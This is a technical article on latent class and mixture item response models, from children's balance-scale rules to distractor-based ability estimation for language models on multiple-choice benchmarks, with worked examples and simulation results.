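A respondent gets items 1 and 3 right and items 2 and 4 wrong. A person of ability 0 gives this pattern of answers with probability 0.29 when comparing features and 0.04 when rotating. If half the respondents use each strategy, the posterior probability that this respondent compared features is 88%.

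Items 1 and 4 do not affect that figure, because they are equally hard with either strategy. The evidence comes only from items 2 and 3, and the posterior would stay at 50% for a respondent who got both right or both wrong. A test intended to separate strategies therefore needs items that are easy with one strategy and hard with the other. Benchmark developers do not usually choose items for this purpose.

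In a numerical example, Mislevy and Verhelst also separate people who tried to answer from people who guessed at random. Guessing is an easy strategy to specify in advance because a random guesser's chance of success does not depend on the item's difficulty.

This is confirmatory use, in which the analyst specifies the classes in advance and checks them against the data. Each class has a meaning from the start, and there are fewer values to estimate, but the analysis can find only strategies that somebody has already thought of. In exploratory use, such as Rost's, the analyst estimates the profiles from the data and interprets them afterwards. Rost thought that Mislevy and Verhelst's estimation method would handle only a limited number of classes and items, and expected the new algorithm to handle four or five classes and 15 to 20 items. An evaluator looking for an unsuspected shortcut in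 benchmark answers would have to use the exploratory approach and then argue for an interpretation.

### Children and the balance scale

Developmental psychologists have compared rules with latent classes most closely on the balance-scale task. A child sees a beam with weights on pegs at various distances from the centre and predicts whether it will tip left, tip right or stay level. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the centre and compare the products.

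The psychologist Robert Siegler proposed in 1981 that children use one of four rules. With Rule I, a child compares only the numbers of weights. With Rule II, the child also considers distance, but only if the numbers are equal. With Rule III, the child always considers both and guesses when they point in opposite directions. Rule IV is the correct method. *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015) lists the percentage of correct answers that each rule should produce. The table gives these percentages for Siegler's six item types, with an average for a test with equal numbers of each.

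| Item type | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and distances equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only weights differ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only distances differ | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict, side with more weights goes down | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict, side with greater distance goes down | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict, beam stays level | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
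| Average | 50 | 67 | 67 | 100 |

Rules II and III give the same average score, but their profiles cross. A child who moves from Rule II to Rule III gets worse at conflict items where the side with more weights goes down, which is hard to explain by a rise in ability. Rules I and II have ordered profiles, but the whole gain from Rule I to Rule II falls on one type of item, which suggests a different rule. Classes found in real data can also have nearly the same average score. In *Inquiry-Based Learning and Conceptual Change in Balance Beam Understanding*, children in a class that matched one of the expected strategies averaged 61.9% correct, and those in a class that matched none averaged 60.5%.

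Siegler assigned a child to a rule if enough of the child's answers agreed with it, but the cut-off was arbitrary. Jansen and van der Maas (1997), in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, replaced the cut-off with a statistical test of how many rules, and which ones, are needed to explain the data. They analysed the answers of 484 pupils in Grades 7 and 8. They found classes that corresponded to rules, including some that Siegler had not proposed, but no class that used the correct rule. The rules of children in transition were hard to identify.

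*Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007) describes one of the additional rules, which was among the most common from the age of 11. In one version, a child adds the number of weights to the distance on each side and compares the sums. With four weights at distance 1 on the left and two at distance 2 on the right, the beam stays level, because both products are 4. The sums are 5 and 4, so a child who adds will wrongly predict that the left side goes down. On other conflict items, adding gives the right answer. An analyst who used only Siegler's four rules would have had no category for these children. *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task*, by Van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen, describes Siegler's scoring method as similar to a very restricted form of latent class analysis.

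Jansen and van der Maas applied the same analysis to the answers of a neural network that McClelland built in 1989. McClelland and Jenkins had argued that this network acquired balance-scale rules in sudden jumps, as children seem to. The latent class models did not fit the network's answers, and Jansen and van der Maas concluded that rules could not describe its behaviour. The network was far simpler than a language model, so the result does not carry over to language models, but it is an early case where latent class analysis gave evidence against a claim that a machine was following rules.

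Later work supports the rules in children, with some exceptions. Jansen and colleagues report that Rule I and the compensation rule (their name for the addition rule and its variants) reappeared when researchers analysed separate parts of a test. They doubt that Rule III is a proper rule, because children seemed to alternate between it and Rule II. Hofman and colleagues analysed paper-and-pencil answers from 779 children and chose nine classes by BIC. Six had a clear interpretation, including Rules I, II and IV and the addition rule, but some of these six were poorly separated. The average posterior probability of membership was 0.95 for Rule I but only 0.65 for Rule II and for the addition rule, which is below the usual 0.70 guideline.

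The competing theory holds that all children weigh up both kinds of information and differ only in how much importance they give to each. Hofman and colleagues turned this into a formula:

balance of evidence = α × (difference in weights) + (1 − α) × (difference in distances)

They estimated α separately for each child. In the paper-and-pencil data, 36% of the children had an α of exactly 1, meaning that they responded only to the number of weights. If children differed only in degree, the estimates should have formed a single hump instead.

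Results differed in an online game, where children had twenty seconds per item, received feedback and earned rewards. Only 4.2% of these children had an α of 1. BIC selected four classes for the 566 children in the main analysis, but none matched Rule I, II or IV. Children in these classes were more often right when the two products were further apart, and Hofman and colleagues concluded that the differences between children were more a matter of degree. The classes found may therefore depend on how the test is given.

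### Classes that come from the distribution of ability

Rost also simulated a data set with a single group that fitted the Rasch model. Fitting three classes to these data produced classes with 24%, 27% and 41% of the sample, none of which looked negligible. The order of item difficulty was nearly the same in all three, with some swaps between neighbouring items. The program had fitted chance variation, and AIC correctly favoured one class.

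This safeguard can fail when the analyst makes a wrong assumption about how ability is distributed. Sen (2014), in *Robustness of Mixture IRT Models to Violations of Latent Normality*, simulated tests in which everyone belonged to one class but ability did not always follow a normal distribution. Sen then fitted mixture models on the assumption that it did. The table shows how often BIC correctly selected one class over two for a mixed Rasch model, with 50 simulated data sets per cell.

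| True distribution of ability | 10 items, 600 respondents | 10 items, 2,000 respondents | 28 items, 600 respondents | 28 items, 2,000 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 49 | 39 | 50 | 50 |
| Skewed | 41 | 22 | 50 | 50 |
| Uniform | 3 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| Two humps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the distribution of ability had two peaks, BIC selected two classes every time. With uniform ability and 28 items, BIC correctly selected one class in 49 of 50 cases with 600 respondents but in none with 2,000, probably because a smaller misfit is enough to justify extra parameters when the sample is larger. AIC did worse, and with ten items and 2,000 respondents it never selected one class, even when ability was normally distributed.

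This happens because a mixture of normal distributions can imitate many other shapes. An analyst who allows only one normal distribution per class can fit a second hump only by adding a class. Rost's version of the mixed Rasch model avoids this error because it estimates the share of each class at each total score and assumes no shape for ability. The error is still a risk for benchmarks, since the distribution of ability could easily have two humps when the respondents include both small, old language models and large, new ones.

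In Sen's simulations, more flexible item response models led to the error less often, though the improvement varied by condition. One of these models also gives each item a discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. With that model, BIC almost always gave the correct choice when the ability distribution had two humps, but it did so only 6 times in 50 with skewed ability, ten items and 2,000 respondents. Adding a guessing parameter for each item raised the number of correct choices to at least 33 out of 50 in every condition.

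Unequal discrimination or local dependence between items can also create spurious classes. Sen cites simulations by Alexeev, Templin and Cohen in which a single highly discriminating item was enough to make a mixed Rasch model produce a second class.

### Rival explanations for a class

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show why classes that differ only in ability are not evidence of different strategies. Suppose that the chance of a given row of answers, P(row | θ), depends on ability in the same way in every class, and that f(θ | c) is the distribution of ability in class c. Then

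Σ π(c) × ∫ P(row | θ) × f(θ | c) dθ = ∫ P(row | θ) × f̄(θ) dθ

where f̄(θ) = Σ π(c) × f(θ | c) is the distribution of ability in the whole sample. The left side describes several classes and the right side describes one, but they give every row of answers the same probability. No amount of data could distinguish them.

They therefore recommend comparing three models: one with a single class, one with several classes that differ in ability but share the same item properties, and one that also lets some item properties differ between classes. If the second model fits better than the first, the reason may simply be that ability is not normally distributed. Only a further improvement from the third model suggests that some respondents find different items hard than others do.

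Even then, the data do not show which items have changed. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items and two groups. One group finds items 4 and 5 easier than the other group does, by 0.6 and 0.8 on the ability scale, and the other three items equally hard. In an equivalent description, that group is 0.8 more able on average. Item 5 is then equally hard for both groups, while items 1 to 3 are 0.8 harder for the more able group and item 4 is 0.2 harder. The two descriptions predict the same answers. To choose between them, an analyst needs a reason to believe that particular items work the same way in both groups. The difference in difficulty between two items is safer to interpret because it changes by the same amount from group to group in both descriptions.

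Even when classes pass these checks, Wallin and Huang warn that "the fitted mixture does not establish which process produced them". Respondents may have interpreted the wording differently or had different response styles. There may also be no separate groups, and the classes may appear only because the analyst assumed the wrong distribution of ability or left out a second ability. An omitted second ability could explain Rost's physics result, since people whose theoretical and practical knowledge varies gradually could also produce crossing profiles.

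Wallin and Huang conclude that investigators need information from outside the answers to learn what a class represents. Van der Maas and Jansen collected such information for the balance scale in 2003 by timing children's responses. A child who follows Rule II has no reason to look at distance when the numbers of weights differ, so conflict items should take little time. But Jansen and colleagues report that children whose answers fitted Rule II took unexpectedly long on these items, apparently because they were attending to distance.

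## What the choice of wrong answer adds

Rost's mixed Rasch model uses only whether each answer was right or wrong, so it treats all distractors alike. In the earlier example of a content class and a letter class, much of the evidence for a respondent's class came from which distractor they chose. A statistical model of that choice might separate respondents who miss the same items for different reasons. But it also has to account for ability, because strong and weak respondents may prefer different distractors even when they use the same strategy.

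### Bock's nominal response model

In 1972 Bock, in *Estimating item parameters and latent ability*, gave every option of an item two properties, a slope a and an intercept b. A respondent of ability θ chooses option k with probability

P(k | θ) = exp(a(k) × θ + b(k)) ÷ Σ exp(a(h) × θ + b(h))

The sum runs over all the options h of the item, including the key. "Nominal" means that the options have no order fixed in advance. The intercept sets how attractive an option is to a respondent of ability 0, and the slope sets how its attractiveness changes as ability rises. The choice probabilities depend only on the differences between options in slope and intercept, since the odds of choosing k over h are exp((a(k) − a(h)) × θ + b(k) − b(h)). An item with K options therefore has 2 × (K − 1) free parameters.

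Penfield (2014), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Polytomous Item Response Theory Models*, gives an example with four options. The key has a slope and an intercept of 0. The distractors have slopes of −1.5, −2 and −1.5 and intercepts of 0, 0 and −1. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| Ability | Key | Distractor 1 | Distractor 2 | Distractor 3 | Information added by the choice of distractor |
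|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1% | 24% | 66% | 9% | 138% |
| −1 | 7% | 31% | 51% | 11% | 29% |
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 11% | 7% |
| 1 | 69% | 15% | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 2 | 92% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Distractor 2 has the lowest slope and appeals mostly to the weakest respondents, so choosing it is a sign of lower ability than choosing distractor 1. Distractors 1 and 3 have the same slope, and distractor 1 is 2.7 times as popular as distractor 3 at every level of ability, so the choice between them gives no evidence about ability.

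The last column uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely an answer locates a respondent's ability. In Bock's model it has two parts:

information = P × (1 − P) × D² + (1 − P) × V

P is the probability of choosing the key. D is the difference between the key's slope and the average slope of the distractors, and V is the variance of the distractors' slopes. The average and variance are weighted by how often respondents at a given ability choose each distractor. The first part is the information from knowing only whether the answer was right. The second part is the information added by knowing which distractor the respondent chose. It is zero if all the distractors have the same slope, and it shrinks as wrong answers become rare.

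This agrees with what Bock found in a large set of answers to twenty vocabulary items. Taking account of which distractor people chose made ability estimates substantially more precise for people below the median and hardly changed them for people above it.

Bock's model assumes that respondents of equal ability have the same probability of choosing each option, so it cannot represent two equally able respondents who use different strategies. It also handles guessing badly. In Penfield's example, respondents at ability −2 choose the correct option 1% of the time, although picking at random would give them 25%.

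### A hidden "don't know" state

Thissen and Steinberg dealt with guessing in 1984 by adding an unobserved option, "don't know", with its own slope a(0) and intercept b(0). Respondents in this state still have to choose one of the printed options, and a share g(k) of them choose option k. The probability of observing option k becomes

P(k | θ) = [exp(a(k) × θ + b(k)) + g(k) × exp(a(0) × θ + b(0))] ÷ Σ exp(a(h) × θ + b(h))

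where the sum now includes the hidden option. The shares g(k) add up to 1, and they need not be equal.

De Ayala (2009) fitted this model to four science items answered by 1,799 people in a teaching example, *Application of the MC Model to a Science Test, MMLE, MULTILOG*. The data come from the Canadian part of a 1995 international study, according to a companion example that uses Bock's model, *Application of the NR Model to a Science Test, MMLE, MULTILOG*. On the first item, the estimates put about 24% of people in the "don't know" state. Of these, 24% chose option 1, 29% the key, 4% option 3 and 43% option 4, so they were evidently not choosing at random.

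The estimates also separate ignorance from partial knowledge. At an ability of −0.5, few people are in the "don't know" state and about 39% choose option 3. At much lower abilities, nearly everyone is in that state and only 4% choose option 3. The probability of a correct answer dips to about 20% near −0.5 but is 29% among the weakest, so people with partial knowledge do worse on this item than people who know nothing.

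That dip complicates scoring because choosing the key can then count as evidence of lower ability. Revuelta showed in 2005 that neither Bock's model nor Thissen and Steinberg's guarantees that choosing the key raises a respondent's estimated ability.

The evidence for the extra "don't know" state in these data is weak. Adding this state required 20 more parameters than Bock's model and raised twice the log-likelihood by 29.1, just short of the 31.4 needed for significance at the 5% level. BIC was 589 with the state and 468 without it, which clearly favours Bock's model. The estimates were also imprecise. On the first item, the slopes of the "don't know" state and option 1 differed by 14.0, with a standard error of 8.1.

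The "don't know" state differs from a latent class because it applies to one respondent on one item. The same person can know the answer to item 1 and guess on item 2. The *Microstate Response Model* (2026) extends the idea to data that record only whether each answer was right or wrong, where a wrong answer may have several hidden reasons. It applies Bock's formula to those reasons without fixing in advance how many there are or what they mean.

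### Eliminating options and then guessing

The Nedelsky model builds a specific strategy into the formula. Its name comes from Leo Nedelsky, who proposed a method for setting pass marks in 1954 based on a borderline test-taker who rules out some options and guesses among the rest. Bechger, Maris and colleagues (2003), in *The Nedelsky Model For Multiple Choice Items*, credit Verstralen and Verhelst with turning this into a statistical model. It has two steps:

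1. The respondent considers each distractor separately and recognises distractor k as wrong with probability exp(θ − β(k)) ÷ (1 + exp(θ − β(k))), where β(k) is the difficulty of ruling it out. The respondent never rules out the key.
2. The respondent picks at random among the options that remain.

The first step treats each distractor as a Rasch item. Suppose a four-option item has distractors with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. A respondent of ability 0 rules them out with probabilities of 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27. Summing over the combinations of options that could remain gives a 46% chance of choosing the key, and 9%, 17% and 28% chances of choosing the three distractors, from easiest to hardest to rule out.

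A respondent of very low ability rules out nothing and has a 25% chance of choosing each option, while one of very high ability rules out everything but the key. Between these extremes, the key is more probable than any distractor because the respondent never rules it out. The Nedelsky model therefore cannot describe a distractor that attracts weak respondents more than the key does. The science item above seems to have such a distractor, since 43% of people in the "don't know" state chose option 4 and 29% chose the key.

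Bechger and colleagues compared how much information about ability three kinds of record contain. A record of the options the respondent ruled out contains the most, followed by a record of the option chosen, and then a record of whether the answer was right. The last two are equally informative if the item has only one distractor or if all its distractors are equally hard to rule out. In their example, the chosen option was only slightly more informative than whether the answer was right, while the ruled-out options were far more informative. Because the final guess is random, much of what the respondent knew is lost when only the chosen option is recorded.

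The Nedelsky model assumes that every respondent eliminates options, so fitting it does not show that anyone used this strategy. To find out whether only some respondents eliminate options, an analyst would have to compare the Nedelsky model with other models or combine several models in a mixture.

### Classes drawn to different distractors

A mixture allows respondents of equal ability to prefer different distractors. Bolt, Cohen and Wollack (2001), in *A Mixture Item Response Model for Multiple-Choice Data*, assign respondents to latent classes and give each class its own intercepts in Bock's formula:

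P(k | θ, c) = exp(a(k) × θ + b(k, c)) ÷ Σ exp(a(h) × θ + b(h, c))

Here c is the class, and b(k, c) is the intercept of option k in that class. The slopes are the same for everyone.

An invented English test shows what such classes add. Every item has a key, a distractor with a verb error and a distractor with a punctuation error. The key's intercept is 1 in both classes. In the verb class, the intercepts are 0.5 for the verb error and −0.5 for the punctuation error. In the punctuation class, these two values are swapped. At ability 0, both classes choose the key 55% of the time, their favoured distractor 33% of the time and the other distractor 12% of the time. If the two distractors have the same slope, the classes are equally likely to be right on every item at every ability, so no analysis that scores answers only as right or wrong could separate them, however many people took the test.

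When the chosen options are recorded, each verb error a respondent chooses multiplies the odds that they belong to the verb class by about 2.7, and each punctuation error divides those odds by the same amount. If the classes are equally large, a respondent who misses ten items and chooses the verb error on eight of them has a 99.8% posterior probability of belonging to the verb class. For someone who misses only one item and chooses the verb error, the posterior is 73%. Correct answers provide no evidence about class, so the best respondents are again the hardest to classify.

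Bolt and colleagues applied their model to a real test of English usage, where it distinguished examinees by the type of distractor that disproportionately attracted them. They estimated parameters and class memberships by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws a long series of plausible values instead of searching for a single best set. They also simulated a diagnostic test to check how accurately the method recovered item properties and classified examinees. An ordinary benchmark would probably be harder, because its distractors seldom fall into types that recur across items.

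The classes also account for a form of local dependence, in which people who choose a verb error on one item are more likely than others of equal ability to choose one on the next. Bock's model cannot explain this association, which disappears within each class. A preference for verb errors could, however, reflect what a respondent has learned about grammar rather than a different strategy. Letter preference would be easier to recognise because it would raise the same letter's intercept across items, regardless of the options' content.

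Researchers have applied similar mixture models to response strategies outside achievement tests. *Disentangling qualitatively different faking strategies in high stakes personality assessments* (2025) models some respondents as answering from their actual traits and others as faking. The method classified respondents accurately in a simulation, and three real data sets supported the classes specified in advance.

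### Option probabilities from 189 language models

Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, were the first to apply Bock's model to language models. They tested 189 language models, released between February 2019 and May 2026, on 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, and the set included recent large systems such as DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Kimi-K2.6. The items had 2 to 10 options, and 5.82 on average.

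They switched reasoning off and recorded the probability of each option letter as the first token of the reply, instead of asking for a written answer. When a company's interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens, they assigned zero probability to any option missing from that list.

A set of option probabilities can contain more information than a single choice. Human test-takers can give something similar by dividing counters among the options according to how correct each seems. *IRT models for subjective weights of options of multiple choice questions* (2000) calculates that this method would give more than twice the information of right-or-wrong scoring, so a test less than half as long could be just as accurate.

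For language models, the probabilities also reflect habits unrelated to an item's content. Fei and colleagues added three terms to Bock's formula to capture them.

Two language models can rank the options in the same order but differ in how strongly they favour the first. Each model's sharpness is a positive number s that multiplies its preferences. If a model with s = 1 gives four options probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, doubling s keeps the order the same but changes the probabilities to 94% for the first option and 2% for each of the others.

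**Position preference.** Each language model has a number v(k) for every position, such as A or B, that raises or lowers its preference for whatever option appears there. With both terms, the preference for option k is

u(k) = s × (a(k) × θ + b(k) + v(k))

**Fallback.** On hard items, a language model may rely less on the content and more on a habitual pattern of letters. The weight of this fallback, G, lies between 0 and 1:

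G = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(κ × (θ − β) − w))

Here β is the item's approximate difficulty, calculated from its slopes and intercepts. The numbers κ and w are the same for all language models and items. G rises as the item becomes harder relative to the language model's ability. For example, with κ = 1 and w = 0, G is 0.12 when ability is two units above the difficulty, 0.50 when they are equal and 0.88 when ability is two units below.

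Each language model also has its own fallback preference r(k) for every position. The final formula combines the two sets of preferences:

P(k) = exp((1 − G) × u(k) + G × r(k)) ÷ Σ exp((1 − G) × u(h) + G × r(h))

Suppose the correct answer is B. The language model's content preference u is 2 for B and 0 for the other options, and its fallback preference r is 2 for A and 0 for the others.

| Weight of fallback, G | A | B (key) | C | D |
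|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 71% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 37% | 13% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 13% | 11% | 11% |

The formula blends the two preferences within every answer, so the language model never switches between strategies. A language model that did switch, working from the content half the time and favouring A the other half, would choose A and B 40% of the time each.

### How well the added terms predict answers

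Fei and colleagues tested the formula by hiding a fifth of the pairs of language model and item at a time and predicting them from the rest. The table shows how often each statistical model correctly predicted whether the language model was right, and how often it predicted the language model's most probable option.

| Statistical model | Right or wrong | Option |
|---|---|---|
| Best right-or-wrong model | 0.823 | 0.643 |
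| Bock's model, fitted to the most probable option | 0.815 | 0.670 |
| Bock's model, fitted to all option probabilities | 0.816 | 0.657 |
| Full model with all three terms | 0.840 | 0.707 |
| Full model without sharpness | 0.838 | 0.704 |
| Full model without position preference | 0.838 | 0.706 |
| Full model without fallback | 0.838 | 0.705 |

The right-or-wrong model cannot predict which distractor a test-taker will choose, so the researchers divided its predicted share of wrong answers according to each distractor's popularity in the training data. Bock's model improved on this by letting a distractor's popularity change with ability. The three added terms improved the predictions further.

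Most of that gain does not depend on any single term. Removing all three turns the full model into Bock's model fitted to all option probabilities and lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points. Removing one term lowers it by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, evidently because the remaining terms can account for much of what the removed one described. Position preference and fallback both describe a preference for particular letters, and fallback also weakens content preferences on hard items, as lower sharpness would.

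### Ability estimated from wrong answers

Averaged over items and abilities, recording which distractor was chosen added 101% to the information in a right-or-wrong record, and there was a gain on every benchmark. Fei and colleagues explain why with a science item whose correct answer is "the Sun". "Saturn" is a plausible distractor that attracts language models with partial knowledge, so knowing that a model chose it is more informative about the model's ability than knowing only that it was wrong. Fei and colleagues call a distractor informative if it is the most probable answer at some level of ability. Newer benchmarks tend to have more of these, and many recent ones have more than one per item.

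The 101% figure depends on how well Bock's formula describes the items, since it comes from the fitted slopes and intercepts. García-Pérez (2014), in *Multiple-Choice Tests*, argues that statistical models of this family misestimate item information. The figure is also an average, and respondents differ. A language model that is nearly always right, for example, gives few wrong answers to learn from.

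In a second test, the researchers estimated the item properties from four-fifths of the language models, then estimated the ability of each remaining language model using only its wrong answers. The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.943 with the ranking based on full information (a value of 1 means that two rankings are identical). The ranking based on right-or-wrong records had a correlation of 0.979 with the same full-information ranking. Some of the 0.943 correlation may reflect which items a language model missed rather than which distractors it chose, because strong language models mostly miss hard items.

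A comparison with outside ratings suggests that response habits unrelated to content can distort ability estimates. The researchers compared ability estimates for 48 language models with the models' ratings on Arena.ai, a site where people choose between pairs of replies to open-ended prompts. Plain accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.866 with those ratings. Bock's model had a lower correlation, 0.831 when fitted to the most probable option and 0.766 when fitted to all option probabilities. With the three added terms, the correlation rose to 0.920. Using the distractors therefore improved the ranking only after the researchers allowed for differences in how language models respond.

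These results are about ability, since a distractor is informative here if stronger and weaker language models choose it at different rates. Evidence of different strategies would require language models of equal ability that choose different distractors. The same limitation applies to the short test that Fei and colleagues derived from their estimates. Its 41 items reproduce the ranking from the full set fairly well (Kendall rank correlation 0.85), but the selection favours items that separate strong from weak language models, and these may separate strategies poorly.

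### Whether the fallback is a strategy

In Fei and colleagues' formula, equally able language models can differ only in the terms for sharpness, position preference and fallback. The fallback term comes closest to describing a strategy, since it represents a language model choosing its favourite letters when an item is too hard. But the evidence for it is slight, because removing it lowers option accuracy only from 0.707 to 0.705. Language models may still fall back on letters, since the position preference term could account for much of the same behaviour.

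The estimates also do not divide the language models into groups. Each language model has its own sharpness, position preferences and fallback pattern, all of which can vary continuously. A few distinct strategies might produce clusters in these numbers, but the formula does not require clusters or test for them. A direct test would be to fit one shared pattern per class and check whether a few classes predict hidden answers as well as 189 separate patterns do.

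The position preferences are also mostly relative to those of the other language models. If all 189 models leaned equally towards A, Bock's intercepts could account for this by making the A option of every item more attractive. Without the fallback term, the two explanations would give exactly the same predictions. The formula is therefore better at detecting an unusual letter preference in one model than a preference that all of them share.

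In one respect the fallback is more realistic than a latent class. Mixture item response models assume that a respondent stays in the same class throughout a test. Zheng (2021), in *A Mixed Membership Rasch Model*, considers this assumption unreasonable in some situations and instead lets each respondent belong partly to every class. A language model might similarly answer easy items from their content and favour one letter on hard ones. Ordinary latent class analysis could represent this only as a class whose members answer the easy items accurately and favour one letter on the rest.

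The largest limitation is that Fei and colleagues took each answer from the language model's first token, with reasoning switched off. The first token often differs from the answer that the model goes on to write, and a model that would normally compare the options and rule some out had no opportunity to do so. The position and fallback terms therefore describe immediate preferences among letters, and may not apply to the same models when they reason before answering.

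## Who or what plays the part of the respondent

In a school test, each row of the response matrix belongs to one pupil, so a class is a group of pupils. With language models, the analyst has to decide what a row stands for, and the meaning of a class depends on that decision. Lin (2027) similarly argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a psychological questionnaire validated on people does not stay valid when a language model fills it in, because changing the respondent changes what the score could mean.

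### Four response matrices

| Rows | Columns | A class is a group of |
|---|---|---|
| Many language models | Items | Language models with the same answer probabilities |
| Passes of one language model | Items | Passes with the same answer probabilities |
| Items | Language models, used as raters | Items with the same correct answer or category |
| Items | Test conditions | Items on which a language model responds to the conditions in the same way |

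Luo and colleagues' matrix has a row for each of many language models, which is the closest match to a human test. A class might consist of models that favour the letter A. If each row is instead one pass through the benchmark by the same model, two classes would mean that the model used one strategy on some passes and another on the rest.

The layout with language models as raters comes from a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for estimating raters' error rates without an answer key. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses it to combine the labels that two language models gave to comments in computer code. Each comment has a hidden true category c. Each language model has a confusion matrix, which gives its probability of assigning each label to comments of each true category. The probability of label a from one language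 model and b from the other is

P(a, b | c) = P₁(a | c) × P₂(b | c)

This is the latent class equation with comments in place of respondents and language models in place of items. As with the two journals, two columns are too few to determine the classes, and the study started its estimation from 400 comments that people had labelled. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the class of a row would be the correct letter. If a language model had a preference for the letter A, its confusion matrix would show too many As whatever the correct letter was. But the classes would group items, so the analyst would still have to compare the confusion matrices to find groups of language models.

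The classes can also be artificial. *AGORA* (2026) explains that if language models rate quality in a few grades but true quality varies continuously, the estimates converge to the class model closest to the truth, although that model is still wrong because it treats quality as discrete.

Test conditions as columns, such as showing or hiding the options, suit experiments on how one language model handles different items.

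### Why the passes of one language model form a single class

Suppose a language model answers each item in a fresh conversation. It uses strategy s on item 1 with probability λ₁(s), and strategy t on item 2 with probability λ₂(t). P(y₁ | s) is the probability that strategy s leads to answer y₁. If the language model draws a strategy afresh for each item and its answers are sampled independently, the probability of a pair of answers is a sum over every pair of strategies:

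P(y₁, y₂) = Σₛ Σₜ λ₁(s) × λ₂(t) × P(y₁ | s) × P(y₂ | t)

The terms with s concern only item 1 and the terms with t concern only item 2, so the double sum splits into a product:

P(y₁, y₂) = [Σₛ λ₁(s) × P(y₁ | s)] × [Σₜ λ₂(t) × P(y₂ | t)] = P(y₁) × P(y₂)

The same step works for any number of items and gives the equation for one latent class, whose profile is an average over the strategies. The passes therefore form a single class however many strategies the language model uses, and running more passes doesn't change this.

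Now take people who each keep to one strategy throughout the test. A single draw of s applies to both items, so the sum stays outside the product:

P(y₁, y₂) = Σₛ λ(s) × P(y₁ | s) × P(y₂ | s)

This is a latent class model with one class per strategy.

Suppose a test has 100 four-option items and A is never correct. A content strategy favours the key and a letter strategy favours A, with the same probabilities as the two classes in the earlier five-item test (0.85 for the favoured option and 0.05 for each of the others). If the language model uses each strategy half the time, it chooses the key and A 45% of the time each on every item. If the strategy is drawn at random for each item, nearly all passes score between 35 and 55, but if it is drawn once per pass, half the passes score around 85 and half around 5. The answer percentages for each item are the same in both cases, and only the correlations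 between answers to different items differ.

If each answer is a fresh draw, an analyst could shuffle the answers within each column, mixing different passes in the same row, without changing the probabilities, so the rows carry no information. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected, mostly from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers per item in each student's run. The released data give the number of times each answer occurred on each item. If the samples are independent, these counts keep everything a latent class analysis could have used.

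Repeated answers show how strongly a language model favours each option. In 77% of Ding's results for GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the samples agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine questions 1,200 times each, without the passages they were based on and with the options in random order. On three of the questions, GPT-4o chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. A single class with probabilities near 0 and 1 accounts for such results, but they do not show how the model arrived at the option it favours.

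The derivation fails if something links the items within a pass, such as a shared conversation, random seed or prompt wording. Lin describes how changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a language model's moral preferences. If an evaluator used one wording for half the passes and another for the rest, the passes might well form two classes. But the evaluator would already know which wording each pass used and could compare the two groups directly.

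People who switched strategies at random from item to item, all in the same proportions, would also form a single class. Classes appear in human data because people differ from one another, and data from many language models can show such differences too. But each language model may mix strategies, so a class might consist of language models that work from the content half the time and favour a particular answer letter the other half. The class profile would then be an average that matches neither strategy.

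### Thousands of items and few language models

A two-class model of Luo and colleagues' 5,761 right-or-wrong items has 1 + 2 × 5,761 = 11,523 parameters, but the matrix contains only 1,348 language models to estimate them from. Many evaluations are far smaller. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 language models on 305 four-option items. A two-class model would need 611 parameters for right-or-wrong answers and 1,831 for the options chosen. Repeating the test would add little, because the researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to 0 so that each language model would always give the same answer. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) has a much larger sample, combining two public leaderboards into 6,544 entries for the exam benchmark MMLU,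 but this is still fewer than the benchmark's roughly 14,000 items.

The ratio of parameters to rows overstates the problem. Once the analyst knows which respondents belong to a class, each entry in its profile is a proportion in one column. In a class of 674 language models, half of Luo and colleagues' sample, the standard error of that proportion is at most 1.9 percentage points. In a class of seven, about half of the Colombian sample, it can reach 19 points. Adding items does not make these proportions less accurate, and it gives more evidence about which class each respondent belongs to.

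The harder problem is finding the classes in the first place, since EM becomes slower and less stable as items accumulate. Lyu and Gu (2025), in *Spectral Clustering with Likelihood Refinement for High-dimensional Latent Class Recovery*, offer an alternative that works even when items far outnumber respondents:

1. With K classes, the matrix of expected answers has only K different rows. A singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns that best reproduce a matrix, therefore keeps most of the class differences and removes much of the chance variation.
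2. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, groups respondents whose simplified rows are close together.
3. The program calculates each group's proportion of correct answers on every item, then moves each respondent to the group that makes their answers most probable.

Lyu and Gu compared this method with two EM programs on simulated data with three classes. The table gives the share of respondents that each method put in the wrong class.

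| Respondents | Items | Lyu and Gu's method | EM in poLCA | EM in LatentGOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 95 | 8% | 30% | 6% |
| 95 | 95 | 18% | 46% | 26% |
| 75 | 150 | 4% | 50% | 28% |

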